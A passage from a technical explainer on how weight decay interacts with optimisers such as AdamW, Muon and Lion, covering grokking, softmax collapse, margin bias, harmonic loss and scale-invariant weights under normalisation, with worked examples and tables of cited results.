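Muon takes a running average of each weight matrix's gradients and replaces all of the average's nonzero singular values with approximately 1, so the step is equally strong in every direction it uses. According to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), decoupled decay then limits the weight matrix's spectral norm, its largest singular value, to 1/λ. In the two-weight example, the weights form a matrix with a single row, whose only singular value is its L2 norm. Muon's steps therefore point along (1, 2), as in gradient descent, and decay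 leads to (0.6, 1.2).

The two limits could differ in how much they help someone interpret the weights. Weights at Lion's limit are all 1/λ or −1/λ. A matrix whose singular values are all at Muon's limit can still have entries that differ in size. With λ = 1, for example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) has two singular values of exactly 1. Rotating the axes does not change singular values, so Muon's limit gives no reason to expect features to line up with individual units.

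These differences appear in practice. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 language models with AdamW and with Muon and compared the singular values of the weight matrices. In the layer they show, AdamW produced some unusually large singular values, while Muon's were closer together. They also constructed a small ReLU network for which the two optimisers reach separate groups of zero-loss solutions. Any continuous path from one group to the other passes through weights with a higher loss.

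For wide two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues proved that the solutions allowed by AdamW's limit form a single connected set. Their proof moves each solution to one in which every second-layer weight is 0, 1/λ or −1/λ, without raising the loss or breaking the limit. Solutions with a discrete second layer therefore exist, but the proof does not show that AdamW reaches them, because the path it uses is a mathematical construction and not the course of training.

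*Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that which classifier Adam favours depends on how the learning rate changes during training, so the choice of optimiser does not determine the solution by itself. Some newer methods also combine two kinds of step, as in *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026), which alternates between Lion and Muon steps. The paper notes that developers trained the language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 with variants of Muon, so results about AdamW may not carry over to the newest models.

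### Can AdamW keep a memorised solution?

A post on an online forum used a small linear model to suggest that grokking is a side effect of AdamW. The model has 100 training examples, all with the target 1, and 101 weights that start at zero. Each of the first 100 weights affects only one example, so it can memorise that example. The last weight is added to every output and represents the general rule, so a model that relies only on this weight also gives the right answer for new examples.

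Gradient descent mostly learns the general rule. The last weight receives a gradient from every example, so it moves 100 times as fast as each of the others. It ends at 100/101 and each memorising weight at 1/101. Adam takes equal steps for all weights, so they all end at 1/2. On a new example, the model trained with gradient descent outputs 0.99 and the one trained with Adam outputs 0.5.

The author first argued that decay would later move AdamW's weights to the same solution as gradient descent, which would look like a sudden switch from memorising to generalising, but retracted this in January 2023. The author had assumed that the loss gradient would counteract decay more strongly for the last weight, because its gradient is larger. But Adam rescales every gradient by its own past size, so it counteracts decay equally for all weights. With full-batch training, AdamW keeps every weight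 at ½ and retains the memorised half of the solution. This is also the solution with the smallest L-infinity norm.

In the author's run with 10 randomly sampled examples per step, AdamW gave less weight to memorisation, but it did so from the beginning, so there was no delayed switch. A rough calculation explains the lower weight. A memorising weight receives a gradient in only one step out of ten, so its average gradient is about 0.32 times the typical size. For the last weight, this ratio is close to 1. The memorising weights therefore move about a third as fast and should end near 0.24, with the last weight near 0.76.

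Tang and colleagues proved that sampling has a related effect in a two-layer image network. In their model, each image contains one patch with a feature that indicates the class and another that is mostly random noise. With large batches, networks trained with either Adam or AdamW fitted the noise and had high test error, even with suitable decay. With small batches and suitable decay, test error was close to zero, because sampling slowed the learning of noise and decay removed what remained. In experiments on CIFAR-10, two standard networks also had much higher test error with large batches.

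The forum example shows that an explanation based on the L2 norm may not hold for AdamW even if it holds for gradient descent. Grokking can still occur with AdamW. Nanda and colleagues observed it with full-batch training in a transformer, which, unlike the forum example, is not linear in its weights.

### How the spread of a feature matters

The same difference appears in a trained nonlinear network when the inputs are rotated. Rotation changes the size of the largest weight but not the L2 norm. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Treny Ortega (2026) used this fact to test whether AdamW treats concentrated and spread-out features differently.

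The networks had 64 ReLU units and learned to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. Each input also included a shortcut, a signal that agreed with the correct class in 95% of the training images. For some networks the shortcut occupied 4 extra inputs, and for others it was spread thinly over 196, with the same L2 norm. At test time, Treny Ortega reversed the shortcut, so networks that relied on it made mistakes. The table gives the accuracy on these reversed images, averaged over ten seeds, at the same training loss:

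| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with an L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| Stochastic gradient descent with a limit on the largest weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

Spreading out the shortcut made no difference to gradient descent with an L2 penalty, as the theory predicts, but it turned AdamW's advantage of 29.9 percentage points into a disadvantage of 22.9. This reversal probably comes from the limit on individual weights, because gradient descent with such a limit produced almost the same pattern (last row). Adam with a penalty showed no clear reversal, so rescaling the gradients was not enough to cause it.

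Many small weights can add up to a strong response. If no weight may exceed B, a unit's response to the shortcut is at most 2B when the shortcut covers 4 inputs, but 14B when it covers 196. A limit on the largest weight therefore favors dense patterns, whereas an L2 penalty depends only on a pattern's overall length. This gives no reason to expect AdamW to produce sparse weights.

AdamW did not behave exactly like the box. When Treny Ortega rotated the digit and the shortcut together, the box lost its advantage over a limit on the L2 norm, but AdamW was still 5.8 to 8.4 points better than gradient descent with an L2 penalty. AdamW's weights also did not gather at the box's limit, 1/λ. With the shortcut on 4 inputs, none of its shortcut weights came within 10% of that value.

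The effect also depended on the shortcut's strength and reliability. Doubling its strength removed AdamW's disadvantage on 196 inputs. When the shortcut agreed with the class in only 80% or 90% of the images, the differences at the same training loss shrank to at most 9 points. The experiment also used much stronger decay than is common for language models. Without decay, AdamW scored 96.2% with the concentrated shortcut and 95.7% with the spread-out one. At λ = 20, where the limit is only 0.05, it scored 75.0% and 31.9%. Strong decay therefore increased the networks' reliance on the shortcut in both cases, but more when the shortcut was spread out.

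### Decay that does not work against the loss

Ordinary decay sometimes pulls a weight towards zero while the optimiser's own step moves it away. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed *cautious weight decay*, which skips the decay for a weight whenever this happens.

In theory, cautious decay removes the bias that ordinary decay introduces. Chen and colleagues show that, in idealised versions of several optimisers, it leads to points where the gradient of the original loss is zero. The weights then move along the set of such points, with some shrinking in absolute value and none growing, until no weight can shrink further unless another grows.

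In the problem w₁ + 2w₂ = 3, plain Adam stops at (−1/3, 5/3). With cautious decay, the weights in the idealised equations continue from there to (0, 1.5), because both absolute values can fall along the way. They stop at that point because going further would increase w₁. This is the sparse solution with the smallest L1 norm. But from (0.6, 1.2) the weights would not move, since lowering either one means raising the other. Cautious decay is therefore not generally biased toward sparse or equal weights, and the starting point still influences the result.

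Chen and colleagues tested the method on language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters. With AdamW, Lion and Muon, it generally gave a lower final validation loss than ordinary decay, without additional tuning. These experiments measured performance, so they don't show whether the resulting weights are easier to interpret.

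## Can a network reach simple, readable weights without weight decay?

Networks can generalise without weight decay, even on tasks where training without it usually ends in memorisation. There is much less evidence that the resulting weights are readable. In several experiments, the main obstacle to generalising was that a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its outputs without learning anything new. Weight decay limits this, but so do other methods.

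### Sudden jumps under plain Adam

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with plain Adam on division modulo 97. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen problems began to improve only after 100,000 steps. In between, the norm of the last layer's weights went through repeated cycles, which they called slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly, then the training loss spiked and the norm levelled off. The earlier layers' outputs hardly changed while the norm grew, but they changed quickly after each spike, and accuracy on unseen problems often jumped at the same time.

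Without decay, their networks rarely generalised late unless slingshots occurred. Raising Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ eliminated the slingshots, and the network then failed to generalise even after 500,000 steps. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps. With weight decay, networks generalised much sooner. Many of the one-layer networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with decay generalised without slingshots.

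The experiment with ε does not prove that the spikes caused generalisation, because Adam's steps become tiny when the gradients are much smaller than ε. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this alone could stop a network from learning.

### A rounding error in the loss

Later work traced the slingshots to rounding. Let the margin m be the correct answer's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the wrong answers' logits. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero once m exceeds about 16.6.

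*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. The standard software returns a loss of zero, a zero gradient for the correct logit, and slightly positive gradients for the wrong logits. In exact arithmetic, the three gradients would add up to zero. Prieto and colleagues call this error *softmax collapse*.

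In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) eliminated the spikes by doing only the loss computation in 64-bit arithmetic. In their account of a slingshot, while the correct answer's gradient is missing, the leftover gradients push the last layer in a consistent direction and Adam's average of squared gradients shrinks. The drift eventually brings some margins back below the threshold, and the missing gradient reappears. Adam divides it by an average that is still tiny, so it takes a huge step. In their calculation, the gradient rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the resulting step is about 40 times the usual size.

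In their division experiment, test accuracy rose with each spike and eventually reached 100%. They suggest that the spikes helped by moving the weights to a different region, where training could resume. But when Barron and colleagues trained a network without decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97, a single spike reduced its test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula for cross-entropy, there was no spike and accuracy rose to 85%. When they did use decay, the correction also raised average accuracy on addition modulo 31 from 94% to 100%.

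### Generalising while the weights grow

Prieto and colleagues showed that rounding can stop learning. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on addition modulo 113, using AdamW without weight decay. With enough training data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when softmax collapse set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With only 40% of the pairs for training, they made no progress on unseen pairs at either precision. To test the cause, the researchers removed the gradient for the correct answers while a network was generalising, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

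The margins grow this large because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after a network gets every training example right. With two possible answers, doubling the margin from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. In many networks, scaling up all the weights by the same factor enlarges the logits. Prieto and colleagues found that after the networks had fitted the data, updates to the output layers pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

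Their first remedy, StableMax, changes how the network converts logits into probabilities. It replaces the exponential of a logit x with x + 1 if x is zero or positive, and with 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives the correct answer a probability of 10/10.2, or about 0.98, which still leaves an error to correct. With StableMax and no decay, networks generalised on three common grokking tasks, including addition modulo 113 with 40% of the pairs. Their weight norm rose substantially as they generalised, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

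The second remedy, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−5, 0), it subtracts (−1.8, −2.4) and keeps (−3.2, 2.4), which is at right angles to the weights. Gradient descent with this change reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. A step at right angles to the weights can only increase their norm, so a shrinking norm cannot explain this result. On modular addition, AdamW with ⊥Grad and no decay also generalised faster than AdamW with the best decay strength tested.

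Neither remedy is a general improvement. On the large image dataset ImageNet, accuracy was 69.3% with ordinary training, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with ⊥Grad.

These results suggest a different role for weight decay, which is to pull the weights back along the direction in which cross-entropy enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is mainly why weight decay leads to grokking. Barron and colleagues calculate that under AdamW, once the network has fitted its data, the two effects should balance with the margin near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In their experiments, the margin matched this formula over many values of ε when they used decay, and kept growing when they didn't.

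### The largest margin

Even without decay, the optimiser is biased towards some solutions. When a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, training with cross-entropy makes its weights grow forever, but their direction can settle. Researchers compare directions by dividing the smallest margin in the training data by the norm of the weights. Gradient descent moves towards the direction that maximises this ratio under the L2 norm. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam instead maximises it under the L-infinity norm.

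Suppose there is one training example, x = (1, 2), and the classifier must give it a positive score, w₁ + 2w₂. The two measures favour different weights:

| Direction of the weights | Score divided by the L2 norm | Score divided by the L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Gradient descent tends toward (1, 2) and Adam toward (1, 1). The same contrast appeared in the 1 + 2 = 3 example, where gradient descent with decay approached (0.6, 1.2) and AdamW approached (1, 1). Adam's tendency toward equal weights therefore doesn't depend on decay.

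Zhang, Zou and Cao leave out ε. They note that with a fixed positive ε, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, but that training rarely lasts long enough for this to matter. Adam's behavior also depends on how the data are sampled. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the largest L2 margin when it uses one example per step.

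The result is weaker for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier proof that gradient descent approaches a KKT point of the L2 margin problem, but such a point need not have the largest margin overall. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) described the bias in other architectures, such as ResNets, as not well understood.

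A large margin can favour readable weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that in a wide enough one-hidden-layer network for modular addition, every neuron of the largest-margin solution uses a single frequency. The theorem measures the network's size with a norm that, for two inputs, sums the cubes of the neurons' L2 norms instead of their squares. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes a network that solves modular addition without concentrating on a few frequencies, so the task alone does not force this structure.

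The same paper cites a proof that very weak decay on a homogeneous network also leads to the largest margin, if training finds the global minimum. In such cases, weight decay mainly changes how long training takes. For linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no decay would take gradient descent around 10¹⁰⁰ steps. With a small decay λ and initial weights scaled up by a factor α, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) gives the time as roughly log(α)/λ.

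### Simpler features or richer ones

The choice of optimiser can also affect how simple the learned features are. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer ReLU network separating two classes of points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent line is more accurate.

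With gradient descent, each neuron's weights pointed along (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the network used only the horizontal position. With Adam, they pointed along (−1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1), which produced a bent boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues proved these results for gradient flow and for Adam without its running averages, assuming unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights. They found similar results in experiments without these assumptions.

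A person could easily read either set of weights. The weights from gradient descent are simpler to describe, but they leave out useful information. Adam also had better test results than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmark datasets with misleading shortcuts. A preference for simple features can therefore make a network easier to describe but less accurate.

### Starting with smaller weights

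A network may not need weight decay if its weights start small. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a small network to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When they halved the standard initial weights, the network generalised quickly at every decay strength, including zero. When they doubled the initial weights, it did not generalise without decay. It generalised late with a decay strength of λ = 0.03 and sooner with λ = 1.

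They explain this with a "Goldilocks" range of weight norms in which networks generalise well. Networks with larger weights can fit the training data without generalising. If only decay shrinks the norm, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising is log(w₀/w_c)/λ, where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which the network generalises. They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 from smaller initial weights and rescaled its weights to the same total norm after every step. This almost eliminated the delay.

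The total norm cannot be the whole explanation, because Prieto and colleagues' networks generalised as their norm rose. In one *Omnigrok* experiment, a network that predicted a property of molecules started with weights three times the standard size and trained without weight decay, yet its test error fell sharply after about 10,000 steps.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives another reason why large initial weights delay generalisation. If a model outputs the product of two weights and both are 10, raising each by 0.5% increases the output by about 1. If both are 0.1, each must grow about tenfold to produce the same increase. A network with large weights can therefore fit its data while its hidden units barely change, which researchers call lazy training. In rich training, the hidden units learn new features. On this view, grokking happens when a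 network starts learning features late in training, and weight decay can speed this up but is not always necessary.

Boursier and colleagues accept that decay can trigger this change, and note that without decay the change tends to come later and be less sharp. They also write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without decay. The molecule experiment appears to be a counterexample. The disagreement may come from the idealised case in which the training error is exactly zero. The gradient of the squared error is then also zero, so without decay the weights stop moving, whereas a real network may still have small errors to correct.

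Prieto and colleagues found that shallow networks trained with squared error could generalise without weight decay, but networks with more than one hidden layer did not. With cross-entropy, no change to the scale of the initial weights was enough to produce generalisation without decay.

Late feature learning matters for interpretability because the hidden weights of a lazy network stay close to their random starting values. These weights contain little information about the task until the network leaves this state, and the features it then learns may still be hard to read.

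### A loss with a finite target

Harmonic loss removes the reward for ever larger outputs. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compare the last layer's input **x** with a weight vector **w**ᵢ for each class i. If dᵢ is the distance between the two vectors, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ(1/dⱼⁿ)

where n controls how strongly the network favours the nearest class. With two classes at distances 1 and 2, the nearer one gets a probability of 2/3 for n = 1 and 4/5 for n = 2. Doubling both distances changes nothing. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, but it can reach zero with finite weights, when **w**ᵢ equals **x**. The weights then show what a typical member of the class looks like.

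Baek and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with one layer of weights. Accuracy was 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. The harmonic weights looked like images of the digits, and most weights for pixels near the edges were almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy weights had no such clear pattern.

The edges are blank because harmonic loss shrinks the weight of a pixel that is always zero, much as weight decay would. The weight adds to the distance, so it receives a gradient equal to the weight times a factor that is usually positive. With cross-entropy alone, the weight receives no gradient and keeps its starting value. Adding weight decay to cross-entropy would also clear these pixels, but Baek and colleagues do not show that comparison.

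They also compared the embeddings that the two losses produced on five small tasks. For addition modulo 31, harmonic networks without attention formed a circle in almost all runs, while standard ones often did not. Harmonic transformers formed circles about as often as standard transformers, but with less unexplained variation. On a task about relatives in a family tree, only the harmonic network without attention recovered the tree's structure.

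These five comparisons used AdamW with λ = 0.01 and an additional L2 penalty on the embeddings for both losses, so they show the effect of changing the loss but not of removing decay. In a separate study of modular addition, standard networks without decay often failed to generalise. With strong decay, they generalised after a long delay, but their circles were less exact than those of the harmonic networks.

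Baek and colleagues also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with harmonic loss. Pairs of related words, such as "jump" and "jumped", formed more regular patterns in its embeddings than in the standard model's, and its validation loss was slightly lower. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), a follow-up, described research on harmonic loss as limited in scope so far.

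### Which of these weights can a person read?

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay, but other networks have done so on modular addition. Rounding at the 32-bit threshold may not explain the difference, because Barron and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues among those who used 64-bit arithmetic to reduce this problem. Training's tendency to enlarge the logits is a more likely cause. Prieto and colleagues' networks also failed to generalise at 64-bit precision on their smallest training set, but succeeded with StableMax. The failures therefore show that decay was important for that training method, but not that the task requires it.

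Most of these experiments did not test whether the weights were readable. Thilak and colleagues measured accuracy, norms and how far the weights moved. The *Omnigrok* experiments without decay measured errors and norms. Prieto and colleagues report how quickly networks trained with ⊥Grad generalised, but not what their weights looked like.

The most direct evidence of readable weights without decay comes from an appendix to their paper. They applied a Fourier transform to the output layer of a network that had learned addition modulo 113 with StableMax. A few frequencies dominated, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. They conclude that this structure can emerge without weight decay driving a cleanup, but call their findings "very superficial results". They did not remove individual frequencies to test whether the network relied on them, or measure whether decay would have made the weights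 cleaner.

Decay might still matter for that last step, because *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* attributes the slow final cleanup to decay alone. A network trained without decay could give correct answers but keep more leftover weights. A few strong frequencies are weak evidence on their own, as Pearce and colleagues' memorising network showed.

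## What does weight decay do when normalisation cancels the size of the weights?

When a normalisation layer cancels the size of the weights, weight decay mainly controls how fast the weights change direction, rather than pushing the network directly towards a simpler function. Under AdamW, the weights' size then depends mostly on the learning rate and the decay strength, and is a poor measure of how much they matter for the task.

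### Weights whose size has no effect

Normalisation layers rescale the signals in a network to a standard size. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, takes a unit's values over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit computes 1 and 5 for a batch of two images, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If all the unit's weights double, it computes 2 and 10, but the normalised values are still −1 and 1. Weights that can be scaled up or down like this without changing the normalised values are called scale-invariant.

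Shrinking scale-invariant weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so it can't make that function simpler. The penalised loss has no minimum, since halving the weights always lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the loss.

Let **w** be a vector of scale-invariant weights. Changing the length of **w** does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to **w**. The gradient's magnitude is also proportional to 1/‖**w**‖, because turning a vector twice as long by the same angle takes a step twice as long.

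When normalisation cancels the size of **w**, the loss gradient is at right angles to **w**. Weight decay pulls along **w**, so the gradient cannot balance it. The argument that only useful weights stay large relied on that balance, so it fails here.

The weights do not vanish, though, because every finite step at right angles to them makes them longer, as with Prieto and colleagues' ⊥Grad. For example, if **w** is (3, 4), with norm 5, and a gradient step adds (−0.4, 0.3), the result, (2.6, 4.3), has a norm of about 5.02.

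### The effective learning rate

That step turned the vector by about 5.7 degrees. If the weights had been (6, 8), the gradient would have been half as large and the vector twice as long, so the same learning rate would have turned it by only 1.4 degrees. For gradient descent, the turning speed is therefore proportional to η/‖**w**‖², which researchers call the effective learning rate. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖**w**‖.

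Without decay, the weights keep growing and turn more and more slowly. Decay keeps them shorter, which raises the effective learning rate.

### The equilibrium norm

The weights stop growing when gradient steps lengthen them as much as decay shrinks them. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated this balance point for several optimisers by treating training as a random walk dominated by gradient noise.

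For an Adam-like optimiser, let r be the typical size of a weight, measured as the root of the average square. A step of typical size η adds η² to r², while decay removes about 2ηλr². The two are equal when

r = √(η/(2λ))

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, r is about 0.071. The weights reach this size from any starting point:

| Step | Start at 0.02, with decay | Start at 0.2, with decay | Start at 0.02, no decay |
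|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.134 | 0.073 |
| 20,000 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.143 |
| 50,000 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.224 |

At equilibrium without momentum, each step is √(2ηλ) times the size of the weights, or 1.4% of it. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 leaves the equilibrium size the same but spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps, so a single step is about 0.3% of that size.

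The formula does not depend on the task. In this model, even a weight whose gradient is pure noise has a typical size of 0.071, so under AdamW a weight can stay away from zero without being useful. Under gradient descent, the equilibrium size of the weights depends on the gradients. If one layer's gradients are 16 times as large as another's at the same weight norm, its weights end up four times as large.

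### Evidence from image classifiers

*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang et al., 2018) tested whether the effective learning rate explains why decay helps networks with batch normalisation. With gradient descent, decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet32 on the image dataset CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Most of the gain came from applying decay to the normalised layers, where it cannot restrict the function the network computes. Applying it to the last layer, which had no normalisation, made little difference.

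They then trained a network without decay but rescaled each layer after every pass through the data to match the norm of the same layer in a network trained with decay. Rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and affects only later training steps. This closed almost the entire accuracy gap between training with and without decay, so most of the benefit of decay came from the weights changing direction faster during training.

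Kosson and colleagues removed decay and directly controlled how fast each weight vector turned, keeping its norm constant. With this method, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.18, the same as with AdamW. AdamW without decay reached 3.21. They also suggest that similar turning speeds across layers may explain AdamW's advantage over Adam with an L2 penalty. In a ResNet-18, all layers turned at similar speeds under AdamW, but under Adam with the penalty the speeds differed by a factor of about 30.

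### Language models that see their data once

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained the same size of GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without decay. Decay with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss, although the loss was higher than without decay for much of the run.

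To find out why, they trained without decay but changed the learning rate at each step to match the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve, although GPT-2 is not exactly scale-invariant. They argue that a higher effective learning rate makes the loss noisier but lets the model make more progress, which becomes visible once the learning rate falls.

The match required 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a faster format that stores each number with 7 bits of fraction instead of 23, the runs without decay diverged. In a separate test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay remained stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed training.

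D'Angelo and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained with different initial learning rates could end with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, so a small norm was not enough to explain good generalisation. They write in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write only "seldom". "Seldom" is safer, because they did not test small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition.

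### When the learning rate falls

Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, which also lowers the equilibrium norm. In the example above, reducing η from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the equilibrium from 0.071 to 0.022. The norm falls slowly, because its square approaches equilibrium at the rate 2ηλ, as *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) points out. The same reduction in η lengthens the time this takes from about 5,000 steps to 50,000.

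*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) traced a rise in gradient norms to scale-invariant weights, whose gradients grow as the weights shrink. The remedy is to lower the decay coefficient λ in proportion to the learning rate η, so that the amount removed per step is proportional to η² and the equilibrium norm stays constant. According to the review *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), this correction kept the norms stable when training on 200 billion tokens and gave a lower final loss than AdamW.

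Defazio's theory covers only layers directly followed by normalisation. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, notes that the correction worked in Defazio's Llama 3 experiments even though most layers there do not meet this condition. Chou derives the same η² rule from a weaker assumption, that updates eventually become independent of the weights.

Chou also questions the geometric explanation. In one test, a modified AdamW cancelled the lengthening caused by the part of each update at right angles to the weights. This hardly changed the weight norm of an image transformer, which reached 77.15% accuracy, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW. But momentum could explain this result. Each update repeats part of the previous ones, which are already in the weights, so it points partly in the same direction as the weights. In the random-walk model with β₁ = 0.9, this overlap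 accounts for about 95% of the growth, so cancelling the rest should lower the norm by less than 3%.

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, applied the η² rule to Muon, whose updates also pointed partly outwards along the weights. In language models with 73 to 932 million parameters, Muon with the η² rule reached standard Muon's best loss in 22–29% fewer steps. In the largest model, the typical weight size fell by about 60% from its peak under standard decay but stayed nearly constant under the η² rule. By the end of training, the weights in the two runs differed in size by a factor of 5.4, although the losses were close, at 2.675 and 2.630.

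### Training length and model width

AdamW's weights can also be seen as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates fade at the rate ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the average reaches back about 10,000 steps. This timescale largely determines how strongly each part of the training data influences the final weights, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025).

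Longer training therefore needs weaker decay. *Power Lines* (2025) describes a rule that lowers λ as the dataset grows, so that the average covers the same share of the run. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), λ = 0.5 mostly gave better results than 0.1, except in the longest runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reduces decay during the run, roughly in proportion to 1/t, which saved about 10% of the computation.

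Apte's comparison used λ = 0.1 throughout. At the largest model's peak learning rate, this gave a timescale of about 2,100 steps in a run of 376,000. The results above suggest that standard Muon might have done better with weaker constant decay, so part of the gain may come from less decay overall.

Engineers often tune the learning rate η on a narrow model and reduce it in proportion to width for a wider one. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that this works best if the weight decay λ rises by the same factor, which keeps ηλ constant. When they widened a language model 16-fold, the best base learning rate stayed at 0.008 with this rule, but rose from 0.008 to 0.064 with λ fixed. The best losses were almost equal, so the advantage of scaling λ was easier tuning.

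The rule also changes the size of the weights. With η divided by 16 and λ multiplied by 16, the equilibrium formula gives weights 16 times smaller. A weight of 0.01 in the wide model may therefore be as prominent as one of 0.16 in the narrow model.

### Which weights in a transformer still have a scale

Most weights in a standard transformer are not scale-invariant. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and normalisation rescales a copy of this total before the next layer uses it. This cancels the overall size of the total, but not the size of one layer's contribution relative to the others.

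| Weights | Effect of doubling them |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | The input counts for more relative to what the layers add |
| Query or key matrix | Attention scores double, so attention becomes more concentrated |
| Value or projection matrix | The attention layer adds twice as much to the total |
| Last matrix of a feed-forward layer | The feed-forward layer adds twice as much to the total |
| Normalisation gains | The signals entering the next layer double |
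| Output matrix | All logits double |

The gains are trainable numbers that multiply the signals after normalisation. Engineers usually exempt them from weight decay, and they can undo much of its effect. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues trained language models with different decay strengths and found that the gains compensated for the different sizes of the query weights, so the queries were equally large across models. But the query, key and value matrices share one set of gains, so the gains could not also correct the size of the attention layer's output, which still depended on decay.

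*Learnable Multipliers* (2026), by the Falcon language model team, treats the equilibrium norm as a harmful side effect of training. The team gave each matrix, row and column its own trainable multiplier, which let training set the scale freely. This improved results with both Adam and Muon.

Scale-invariance also weakens some explanations of why decay favours general solutions. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument assumes that larger weights produce larger logits. Enlarging the weights of a scale-invariant layer does not enlarge the logits, so decay could favour efficient circuits only through the gains, the output matrix or other weights whose size still affects the logits.

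### Why rank and sparsity can still change

Normalisation cancels only the scale that its inputs share. Layer normalisation rescales all the units of a layer together, so the layer as a whole is scale-invariant but the individual units are not. Doubling every weight in the layer leaves the normalised output unchanged, but doubling only one unit's weights increases that unit's influence relative to the others.

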